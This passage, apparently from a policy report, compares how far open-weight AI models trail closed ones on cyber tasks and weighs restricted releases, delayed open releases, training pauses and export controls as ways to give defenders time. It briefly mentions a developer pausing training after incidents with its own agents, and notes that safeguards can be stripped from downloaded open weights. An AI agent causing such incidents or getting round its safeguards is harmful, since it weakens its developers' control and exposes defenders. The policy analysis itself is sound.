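The third row comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the fourth from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Four months is at the low end of these estimates. AISI treats its longer estimate as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated attacks than short tasks. AISI found lags of 6–10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to be narrowing. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. This suggests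 that a model can match Mythos at building some exploits and still trail it overall.

The value of a five-month head start depends on how quickly each defender can use it. A browser maker that ships weekly updates can release about 20 in that time, while a hospital that updates its scanners once a year may not install any. Restricting the model also keeps it from most defenders, who have to rely on the chosen partners to find and fix flaws for them.

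| Deliberate delay | What it holds back | Who can carry on | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Use by outsiders, including most defenders | The developer and its partners | A similar model from someone else, or the developer's decision |
| Delay before an open release | Anyone who wants a copy of the model | The developer | A date set in advance |
| Training pause | The developer's next model, for everyone | Users of existing models and rival developers | The developer's decision |

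Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. Two weeks gave defenders little time to prepare. Anyone who has downloaded the model can remove its safeguards, and Z.ai can't withdraw the copies.

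OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after incidents with its own agents. Such a pause can prevent further incidents during training and give staff time to improve their controls, but it doesn't make existing models less useful to criminals. It also delays any help the next model could give defenders. A developer that pauses alone risks falling behind its rivals, so it has a reason to resume early.

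Governments could impose longer delays. SC Media reports that the United States used an export directive to restrict access to the latest versions of Mythos, but has since lifted it. Kapoor and Narayanan think that keeping such capabilities scarce would require governments to license models and restrict open-weight releases, and that a cheaper way to train models could still defeat the controls. They accept that a short restriction can help defenders prepare, but the organisations that most need the time are often the slowest to use it.
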